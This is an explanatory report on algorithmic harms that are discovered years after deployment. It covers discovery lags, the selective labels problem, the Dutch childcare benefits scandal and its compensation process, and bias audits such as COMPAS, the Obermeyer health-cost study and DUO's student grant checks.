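# AI harms discovered long after deployment: finding, measuring, stopping and repairing them

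## What it means for an AI harm to be discovered late

Organisations use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims an inspector checks and what a person sees next on a phone. Some of these systems do damage for months or years before anyone establishes that they are harmful. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to have a harmful algorithm withdrawn and found that many of the systems had run for months, and some for years, before the public knew they existed. The systems include hand-written rules as well as models trained on data, and simple systems account for many of the best-documented harms. The researchers picked cases with enough public material to build a timeline, so the sample excludes harms that nobody has found.

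Most writers on algorithmic harm never define "harm", as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. Those who do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Feinberg distinguished harms from wrongs, which involve unjust treatment. An employee whom a layoff system selects on sound grounds is harmed but not wronged. Finding a harm after the fact therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a count of the people who lost out does not show how many of them were wronged.

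### From a record to a decision

A model is a procedure that takes recorded facts about a case and returns an estimate. Developers usually build one by fitting it to past records, so that it reproduces the patterns in them. When the estimate concerns a bad outcome, each person's number is called a risk score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that doctors use such estimates to guide treatment, banks to grant loans, colleges to admit students and judges to release defendants before trial.

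A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the cut-off above which the organisation acts. If a benefits office scores claims from 0 to 100 for fraud and sends everything above 80 to an investigator, an honest claimant who scores 85 is a false positive, someone the system wrongly flags. Google's machine-learning course gives the example of a legitimate email that lands in the spam folder, and *INFSCI 2595 · Week 3*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, likens a false positive to a false accusation. If the office lowers its threshold to 60, it will catch more fraud but also flag more honest people.

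Often nobody has recorded what a model ought to estimate, so the developers use a proxy variable, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* mentions the practice of using the cost of people's past health care to estimate how much care they need. Cost understates need for anyone who was ill and could not get treatment.

A model's inputs can also contain a proxy by accident. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, based on patterns in a decade of its own hiring, mostly of men. The model marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, as Frimpong (2026) recounts in *AI Debris*, a paper on what remains after organisations withdraw AI systems. The word and the college names acted as proxies for the applicant's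 sex.

### Three kinds of delay

With delayed onset, the harm itself begins some time after the system's decision or output. For example, a hospital's model leaves a patient out of a preventive programme, and the patient has a heart attack four years later. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) describes this kind of harm when it defines a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact".

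An AI harm is discovered late when it starts at deployment but nobody establishes it until later. For example, a lender's model might reject creditworthy applicants from its first day, and an auditor discovers this only in the third year.

Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to identify because it comes from repetition, and no single output does noticeable damage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the user finds it harder to consider other explanations. The paper also notes that repetition can teach and support people, so an investigator has to name an adverse outcome first and then test whether use of the system contributes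 to it.

Small effects can add up across people as well as over time. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) has a separate entry for harms that are minor individually but severe across a population. It also lists late onset, which it calls "manifestation latency", separately from the invisibility of a harm. This is sensible because the remedies differ. When onset is late, shutting the system down leaves committed harm, which will still appear because of decisions already made. If only discovery is late, the damage exists from the start, and a good enough test could find it in the first month. When harm accumulates slowly, an early test may find nothing because little has accumulated, and a test that looks at one output at a time may never find it.

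These delays can occur together in one system. After the heart attack, the patient's family may take several more years to learn that a model had any part in it.

### Four dates

The history of such a case has four main dates: deployment, first warning, discovery and shutdown. A first warning is an early complaint or internal memo. Discovery is the first documented finding, public or official, that the system causes the harm. Learning that a system exists does not count as discovery, though it often has to come first. According to Johnson and colleagues, the public in Pittsburgh learned of the city's predictive-policing trial after it had run for more than a year.

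In the invented case below, a city housing office uses a model to refuse applications for a rent subsidy, and the model refuses 50 eligible households every month.

| Date | Event | Wrongful refusals so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Deployment: the office switches the model on | 0 |
| October 2019 | First warning: a caseworker sends her manager a memo about odd refusals | 1,050 |
| June 2023 | Discovery: the city's ombudsman publishes a finding that the model refuses eligible households | 3,250 |
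| March 2024 | Shutdown: the office stops using the model | 3,700 |

The discovery lag, the time from deployment to discovery, is five years and five months. The office would have spared 450 households if it had stopped on the day of the ombudsman's report, and 2,650 if it had stopped on the day of the memo. The second figure relies on hindsight, because in October 2019 the manager had only one employee's suspicion and no way to distinguish it from an unfounded one.

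The long delay can come at almost any point between deploying a system and stopping it. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm that cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, beneficiaries could compare their new hours with their old ones. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off. The state abandoned it three years later, after a court had ruled against it. In Oregon, the delay came before the publicity. A tool that predicted child maltreatment had been in a pilot for four years when the Associated Press ran a story on it, and the state decided to halt it two weeks later. Johnson and colleagues describe both cases.

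Organisations sometimes quietly drop a system because of its cost, as Frimpong notes, and an outsider may establish the harm only after the system has gone.

### Why the harm stays hidden

An applicant refused by an automated system sees only their own refusal. The pattern that would reveal a fault in the system appears only across thousands of files, and the people in those files do not know one another. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned sooner than those that agencies or companies applied to people who might not know about them. This makes sense, because consumers can see what a product does and report it. When a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association gave harmful advice, a user published the exchange. An official of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. In contrast, a parent scored by a social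 worker's software has no such exchange to publish and may never learn of the score.

Errors also look like ordinary refusals. Lenders and benefits offices turn people down for good reasons every day, and a wrongful refusal can use the same wording. In *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis, Smuha (2021) distinguishes two obstacles for the person refused. The first, which she calls the knowledge gap, is the difficulty of noticing the harm when the system is opaque, and the even greater difficulty of proving what caused it. The second, the threshold problem, arises when someone notices the harm but judges the loss too small to justify a challenge. The knowledge gap can remain even when losses are large. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, each family had direct knowledge of only its own case.

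The definition of harm also calls for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives the example of a microlending company he once advised, which had repayment data only for the loans its officers had approved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour writes Y(0) for an applicant's outcome if the lender grants the loan (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The lender learns Y(0) only for the people it lends to.

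In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. It can count 35 defaults among the 700, but its repayment records don't show how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, so that number could be anywhere from 0 to 300. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing an untried AI system with human loan officers despite this missing information. For the applicants whom the officers refused and the AI system would accept, the method assumes first that all would default and then that all would repay, which gives an upper and a lower bound. A randomised trial of two live lending policies brings the bounds closer together but does not make them meet.

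A lender's accounts show the money it loses on bad loans, but its records don't show which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A lender that tunes its model on those records will tend to correct the mistakes that lose it money and leave the wrongful refusals, which harm applicants. The same thing happens in bail decisions, the example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the court never learns whether he would have turned up.

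Not every system has this problem. A claim for benefits is either fraudulent or honest whatever the office does next, and a second look at the file can often settle which. In such cases the main obstacle is access, because the operator holds the data. Johnson and colleagues report that outsiders could not query systems that ran inside an agency and often had no realistic records to test them on. Jordan's government refuses to release the poverty indicators that its cash-assistance algorithm uses. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers got round this by working with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that the coalition could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect them. An operator could look up what the coalition needed a great deal of labour to reconstruct, but may have no reason to check.

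Even full access may not be enough to identify harms that accumulate slowly. Li and colleagues describe a user who becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant. The assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because he was already isolated, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from conversation logs alone. An average over all users can hide harm to a particular group, but a careless search through subgroups can produce findings that do not hold up.

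### What a shutdown ends and what it leaves

Shutting down a system stops the flow of harm, which is the new harm the system adds in each period. In the housing example, the flow is 50 households a month. A shutdown does not reduce the stock of harm, which is the accumulated harm that nobody has repaired.

Past decisions make up much of that stock. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after deployment, it did not review the decisions the algorithm had produced. As far as they could tell, no employer re-screened rejected résumés. They did find exceptions. British exam boards replaced all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments, and a settlement in Idaho restored the care budgets that an algorithm had cut.

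Other copies of a system can also stay in use after one customer drops it. Palo Alto dropped its contract with PredPol, a company that sold predictive-policing software, while dozens of other American cities kept theirs. A household that borrowed to cover a lost subsidy still owes the lender after the office has switched the model off. And a score that a clerk once copied into a client's file can influence the next decision by someone who has never heard of the model.

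Frimpong adds habits to the list, such as checklists and screening rules that staff learned from the system and still use. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. No independent account shows how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped its hiring tool, and Frimpong treats any claim about the tool's lasting influence there as inference.

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Being able to stop a system may be less useful when the damage is already widespread by the time anyone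 discovers it.

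## The Dutch childcare benefits case, from the first decisions to the repair

The Dutch tax authority stopped using its risk model for childcare benefits in 2020, but thousands of the parents affected were still waiting for compensation in late 2026. The model had helped officials choose which claims to inspect, but much of the damage came from what officials did next, under rules older than the model.

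### Strict recovery before the model

Dutch parents who work or study pay for childcare and get part of the cost back as a benefit, from about a third for the highest incomes to 96% for the lowest. The tax authority paid the benefit first and checked entitlement afterwards. The law that reorganised these benefits in 2005 had no hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions when a rule had unreasonable results. Officials treated entitlement as all or nothing. The law firm Jaeger Advocaten-belastingkundigen (2023) explains that parents who had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid had to repay the whole benefit, and that the administrative courts accepted this until 23 October 2019.

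In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents owe the other €1,200 but pay only €700. A proportionate recovery would recalculate the benefit on the €11,500 the childcare centre received, which gives €10,350, and reclaim €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family has to repay the full €10,800, 24 times as much.

Customers of De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency, were among the first parents to face such bills. The agency had claimed benefits in their names without telling them they owed a share of the childcare costs. Investigators raided it in 2009, and the tax authority demanded that the parents repay the benefits. In November 2010 the House of Representatives asked the government to recover such money from fraudulent agencies instead, but the minister replied that the law did not allow it. The parents went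 to court and lost at the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefits.

Enforcement became harsher in 2013, after the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits and then leave the country. Just over 800 people had received about €4 million. Parliament demanded stricter checks, and the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to look for childcare centres and childminding agencies that enabled fraud. In many of its cases, the team punished all of an agency's customers on the assumption that 80% of them were fraudsters, though the authority had no figures to support this.

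### The risk classification model

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in the same year. Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International, which analysed the model in 2021, objected that these officials had to look for a fault without being told why the application had scored high.

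One input recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands can also claim the benefit, so nationality could at best be a proxy for something else. Because of this input, a Polish mother could get a higher score than a Dutch mother with the same claim. The newspaper Trouw reported in November 2021 that a low income also raised the score. Low-income families receive the largest benefits, so they also had the most to lose if they had to repay the full amount.

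### From the first warnings to the fall of the government

In April 2014 the tax authority classified 317 customers of Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven, as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality. Officials had visited sixteen of the agency's childminders the previous November and found no evidence of fraud. The CAF team had chosen these families because they used the agency, without needing a risk score.

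Some employees criticized the treatment of parents. One, who handled parents' objections between 2014 and 2016, told his supervisor several times that it was unfair and lacked a sound legal basis. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, warned in a memo that the authority was acting wrongly. Her superiors did not change the policy, and the public learned of the memo only in October 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary, or junior minister, in charge of the repair.

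On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 parents in the Dadim case and recommended compensating them. The report was an official finding of harm, so it counts as discovery for those parents, but it concerned the fraud team and not the model. RTL Nieuws and Trouw brought the affair to wide public attention in September 2018.

The authority dropped nationality from the model that year. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that officials could weigh proportionality case by case. The authority stopped using the model in 2020.

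The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law by using nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014; in May 2018 the tax authority still held them for 1.4 million people. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people whom officials had linked to possible fraud.

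The model's discovery lag was therefore about seven years, from 2013 to July 2020, although anyone with access to the list of inputs could have seen nationality on it in the first month.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, reported in February 2024. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

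### How much of the damage the model caused

The model affected only whether officials checked a family's claim. The damage to the family also depended on what they did if they found something missing.

Good evidence shows that the recovery rules could ruin families even without the model. Parents who won a case against the State at the Overijssel District Court had sued over benefit years going back to 2005, eight years before the model was introduced. By one estimate, about 2,200 families suffered in CAF cases, where investigators started from a suspect agency. Another 8,000 or so parents lost their benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income. The model may have brought some of that second group to an official's attention, but the recovery rules determined how much they had to repay.

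People with ordinary tax debts could repay what they could afford over two years, after which the authority treated the rest as irrecoverable. Parents to whom officials had given the fraud label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", could not use this arrangement. A 2016 internal memo recommended automatically giving the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, but the government later said it did not know whether staff had followed the advice.

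Other accounts put more weight on the model. Amnesty treated the case as one of racial profiling, and *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, a 2026 IamExpat news report, gives algorithmic profiling a central role. There are two good reasons to take this view seriously. First, a parent whom officials checked partly because of her nationality was wronged even if her claim contained an error. Second, the model could score every application, while the CAF team had to work through one agency at a time.

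If the authority had used the same model but recovered money proportionately, the family in the invented example would have faced an unfair check and a bill for €450. If it had instead picked claims at random and kept the all-or-nothing rule, a family with the same shortfall would still have owed €10,800, but foreign nationals would have made up a smaller share of those checked. The model therefore mainly affected who was harmed, while the recovery rule mainly affected how badly. It is harder to tell how many extra families the model exposed to the rule. The compensation figures don't show this, because parents qualify based on how officials treated them, whatever first drew attention to their claims.

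Responsibility for the rule is also disputed. The tax authority and, for years, the Council of State held that the law left no choice. The Council reversed its position in 2019 without a new statute, which suggests that the law had always allowed a milder reading. According to Jaeger Advocaten-belastingkundigen, the Overijssel court took a similar view, ruling that parents had lacked adequate legal protection because the highest administrative judges had not applied the principle of proportionality, and that parents could therefore still go to the civil courts. The State did not appeal, since it did not want to face the parents in court again, but it reserved the right to contest the point in later cases.

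### What stopping did

The tax authority also halted intensive supervision, its closer checks on claims it considered risky, in 2020 and began restarting it in phases from 2025. For about five years, families faced little risk of a new wrongful accusation from these checks, but officials were also less likely to catch real errors before a parent built up a debt. The Council of State's ruling of October 2019 probably did more to reduce the number of new, very large bills than the end of the model did, because the ruling changed what happened to every family with a shortfall.

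Neither step removed the debts families already had. One mother, whose children later sued the State, had her wages seized in 2017. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports, citing the judgment, that she kept €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. The seizure ended only in 2022, two years after the authority abandoned the model. She told the court that she had lost two homes because of the debts, and the State did not dispute this.

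Some of the harm fell on children. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* cites recent estimates that the authorities may have removed almost 5,000 children of affected parents from their homes, and reports that only 5% returned. Two sisters in the report spent several months away from home in 2024 because of the affair's consequences. A committee under Mariëtte Hamer concluded in 2025 that the affair had played a large part in many removals. Debt had put families under stress, and youth-care agencies often decided that the children were better off elsewhere. The committee also found that social workers had often failed to analyse the causes of a family's problems, so nobody dealt with the poverty and debt.

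The size of this effect is uncertain. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the affair had led to more child-protection measures. An average can miss families in which debt was the deciding factor, while a committee that interviews affected families cannot easily establish what would have happened without the debt. Reviewing individual files would help. About 300 of the children have asked parliament for this, and researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to do it since 2022, but EenVandaag reports that the government has not agreed. The government does accept, in its letter to parliament *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), that these young people suffered from a series of state interventions that began with the wrongful recoveries.

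### The repair so far

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023. The table gives the government's figures from March 2026, published in *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026).

| Stage of the repair | Parents |
|---|---|
| Applied for recognition | 69,000 |
| Recognised as victims | over 43,000 |
| Applied for additional damages | about 19,000 |
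| Received additional damages | 3,300 |

The first two stages are largely complete. Every recognised parent gets back the money the authority wrongly collected and receives at least €30,000 in total, with an average of just over €40,000. Parents also get help with debts and free legal aid. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) announced in February that all the assessments were finished, although about 7,400 parents had objected to theirs. The government's report on the first half of the year, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), adds that officials have dealt with nearly all applications for debt relief.

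Additional damages are for losses the standard payment doesn't cover, such as a house, a job or a person's health. These take much longer because someone has to establish what each family lost and whether the recoveries caused it. About 9,000 parents were in the queue at the Committee for Actual Damage, which assesses losses individually. At its existing pace, they would have waited another 15 years, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes. One is MijnHerstel, an online procedure. The other is the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story in an interview. Both routes use standard amounts for each type of loss and end in a settlement.

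Four out of five parents choose the foundation, SGH, although it is slower. IamExpat gives a wait of 180 days there and 45 days at MijnHerstel. In September 2026 Palmen told parliament that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At 300 a month, SGH would complete about 4,500 cases in the fifteen months from October, when just over 10,000 are needed. Around a thousand parents had registered with the foundation and heard nothing further. Palmen set up a task force, but *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, an October report from the Dutch news agency ANP, says that the government is not expected to meet its target.

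Parents have also gone to court just to get a decision. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual damage had stalled completely, and that the agency was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale despite very high penalties. The Council stopped imposing penalties because it thought they made matters worse. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the Central Netherlands District Court imposed them anyway, reasoning that without a penalty parents cannot enforce a judgment. In three cases it gave the agency 66 weeks on top of the statutory 52, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, up to €15,000.

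The general assessments alone come to more than €1.7 billion, based on an average of €40,000 for 43,000 parents. Municipal support for affected families, such as help with housing and work, cost another €300 million in 2025, €100 million more than planned, according to IamExpat. The full cost also includes the organisation that handles the files, additional damages, debts that the State took over, and payments to children.

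### Parents who may have received compensation by mistake

Redress that starts years later can also reach the wrong people. NRC, a Dutch newspaper, reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, which would be nearly half of those recognised. Officials had assumed for years that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without first asking them for evidence. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which summarises NRC's reporting, refers more cautiously to thousands of parents who may have been compensated in error.

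The summary describes a family whose parents received more than €690,000. The tax authority had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from the mother for 2006 to 2009, and she repaid it over eight years without objecting. Two of her children later sued for more than the €8,000 and €10,000 they had received. The ministry responded with an internal register showing that the authority had repeatedly written to the mother for proof that her children attended childcare. The Central Netherlands District Court concluded that the authority had acted lawfully in reclaiming the money and that officials had not been biased against her. The children's lawyer called the reasoning too simple and said an appeal was likely.

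Government auditors checked the register only in 2025, after most of the compensation decisions. The State's lawyer says the auditors found it correct and complete, but the government told parliament in July 2026 that the register was not conclusive. An entry shows that the authority recorded a letter, not that the parent received or understood it. Even a parent who received every letter could have lost a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. NRC's figure is therefore evidence of large-scale mistakes in the scheme, but does not show that 20,000 families suffered no injustice.

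### What the State owes the children

A statutory scheme pays children of recognised parents a flat amount, from €2,000 for those who were under six on 1 July 2023 to €10,000 for those who were already adults. The Central Netherlands District Court refused to depart from the flat amount for two children who had each received €10,000 (Rechtbank Midden-Nederland, 2025).

The Hague District Court took a different approach in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Three children, born in 2006, 2008 and 2010, had brought a civil case against the State for their own losses. The tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother for the benefit years 2007 and 2011 to 2017, though part of this was justified. The State accepted liability to her in 2024 and paid her €197,092, all of which she says went on debts. The children had received between €6,000 and €8,000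 each, and the State argued that this was enough.

The court first rejected the argument that the State was automatically liable to the children because it had acted unlawfully towards their mother. Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports the court's reasoning that the rules the State broke exist to protect the parent who applies for the benefit, and don't protect her children against the kind of damage they described.

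The court then found that the State had breached a separate, unwritten duty of care towards the children. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a government must take a child's interests into account in every decision that affects the child. These children depended on the family income. The authority kept offsetting old debts against new childcare benefits and the mother's rent and healthcare benefits, so the shortages grew until the family was in serious financial distress. The State could have foreseen this, and it had given too little weight to the children's interests. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, the court regarded the flat payment as a helping hand and not as compensation for actual damage, so the payment did not block a civil claim.

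The court called the case exceptional because of the size of the recoveries, the number of years and the effect on the family, and it stressed that other children cannot automatically rely on the outcome. Each would have to show that the State had been careless towards them too, and which of their losses the recoveries caused. Showing which losses the recoveries caused may be difficult even for these three children, since, judging by their file, other problems in the family seem to have affected them.

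It is also an interim judgment (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*), and the State can appeal only after the final one. The court has not yet decided what damage the children suffered, though it expects most of it to be non-financial. It plans a hearing on the next steps once the parties have given their availability for January to April 2027, and has strongly urged them to settle. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about the ruling to Palmen on behalf of three parliamentary parties (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

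## Finding bias in risk scores by outside audit

Most biased risk scores have no obvious sign of bias such as the nationality input in the Dutch tax authority's model. To find the bias, someone has to compare how the score treats different groups of people, and operators often don't. In an outside audit, people independent of those who built or run the system make the comparison instead. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages. Auditors identify a possible harm, choose a standard, measure the system against it, and take the result to the operator, a regulator or the public.

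### Getting the data

An auditor first needs the scores, or the decisions that followed from them. These are easiest to get when the organisation using the scores cooperates. The Dutch student finance agency DUO commissioned an audit of its own risk score and supplied the data. Other auditors rely on records requests. The American newsroom ProPublica got the scores of more than 7,000 defendants from a Florida sheriff's office this way. In Britain, the Public Law Project obtained an internal government assessment of a model that vets benefit payments. The assessment showed statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

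Records requests can also fail for years. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) first asked Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, about its risk scores in October 2021. The agency rejected nearly every request over the next three years, and the newsroom went to court twice. It made progress only after learning that ISF, the agency's supervisory body, had examined one of the models in 2018. The agency had refused to hand over the data behind ISF's report, but ISF released it.

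The auditor also needs outcomes, such as whether a flagged claim contained a mistake. Operators usually learn these only for the people they check, which is the selective labels problem. Checking a random sample avoids this problem. The Swedish dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports explains in its account of the method that the random cases show how often each group makes mistakes, regardless of how the model scores them.

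Group membership is often the hardest part. European data protection law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, and many agencies hold none.

### Choosing what to compare

In the invented example below, a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation. A random sample has shown how many claims in each of two groups contain a mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
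| Claims with a mistake | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged claims with a mistake | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged claims without a mistake | 80 | 40 |
| Selection rate (flagged claims out of all claims) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision (claims with a mistake out of flagged claims) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (flagged claims out of claims without a mistake) | 10% | 4.4% |

An auditor who looked only at precision would find no disparity, because investigators find a mistake in 60% of the flagged files from either group. But a claimant in group A who has done everything right is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B. Group A is also selected at twice the rate of group B. The office could defend that difference by pointing out that group A makes twice as many mistakes, but 80 people in group A are still investigated without having made one.

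### The COMPAS dispute

An argument over these measures began in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The score draws on a questionnaire and criminal records, and race is not an input. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica compared defendants' scores with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 48% of White defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

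Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected both the finding and the measure. It argued that a given score should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and White defendants. COMPAS did fairly well by that standard. Among the defendants it labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why they can coexist. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Then:

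false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders flagged

The formula follows from counting. The number of correct flags is the number of reoffenders times the share of them flagged. Precision determines how many wrong flags there are for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same share of reoffenders flagged but different reoffending rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. In the Florida data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities, except when the groups have equal rates or the model predicts perfectly.

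An operator therefore has to choose which disparity to accept. In the benefits example, the office could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4% at the same precision, but it would catch 27% of that group's mistakes instead of 60%.

The proof does not show which measure matters most. If people can lose their freedom or income because they are flagged, there is a good case for using the false positive rate, because it measures how often people who have done nothing wrong are flagged. Northpointe's defence also depends on the outcome data. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests, and if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, equal precision in predicting arrests does not mean equal precision in predicting crimes.

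### Health-care costs as a stand-in for need

A score can pass Northpointe's test and still disadvantage a group because it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. The model predicted each patient's future health-care costs from past insurance claims and did not use race.

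A large teaching hospital gave the researchers its records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Because they had the scores, the costs and the medical records, they could check the model against illness as well as spending. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. But at that cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8.

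This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year per Black patient than per White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. In a simulation, the researchers removed the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those put forward from 18% to 47%.

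The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they built a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study shows who missed out on extra help, but does not measure how much sicker those patients became as a result. Nobody could have found the bias by looking for race among the inputs or checking the cost predictions.

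### DUO's checks on student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who claimed it while living at home, DUO gave every recipient a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher. Staff then worked through the list and chose whom to visit. DUO piloted the method from 2009 and used it regularly from 2012 until June 2023.

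DUO's system used fixed weights and no machine learning. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. The criteria had been public since 2012. Yet Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned, found no sign that parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency that the criteria might be biased. In 2019, after the childcare benefits affair, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly. It did not, but DUO apparently never checked for indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage.

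The concern became public in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, so this was a reason to investigate but did not prove bias. Algorithm Audit could not test the claim in its first report because Statistics Netherlands had not yet supplied data on students' origins. The Dutch cabinet admitted indirect discrimination in March 2024, based on a separate study by the accountants PwC. That study found that students in neighbourhoods with many migrants had probably faced more checks than their scores would predict.

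The data arrived in May 2024 as group totals, without any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students at each stage in 2014. Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely to receive a high-risk label, 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a home visit, and three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The auditors then tested whether the criteria were proxies for origin. Low-level vocational education and living near parents both correlated strongly with a non-European background, which explains the doubled rate of high-risk labels.

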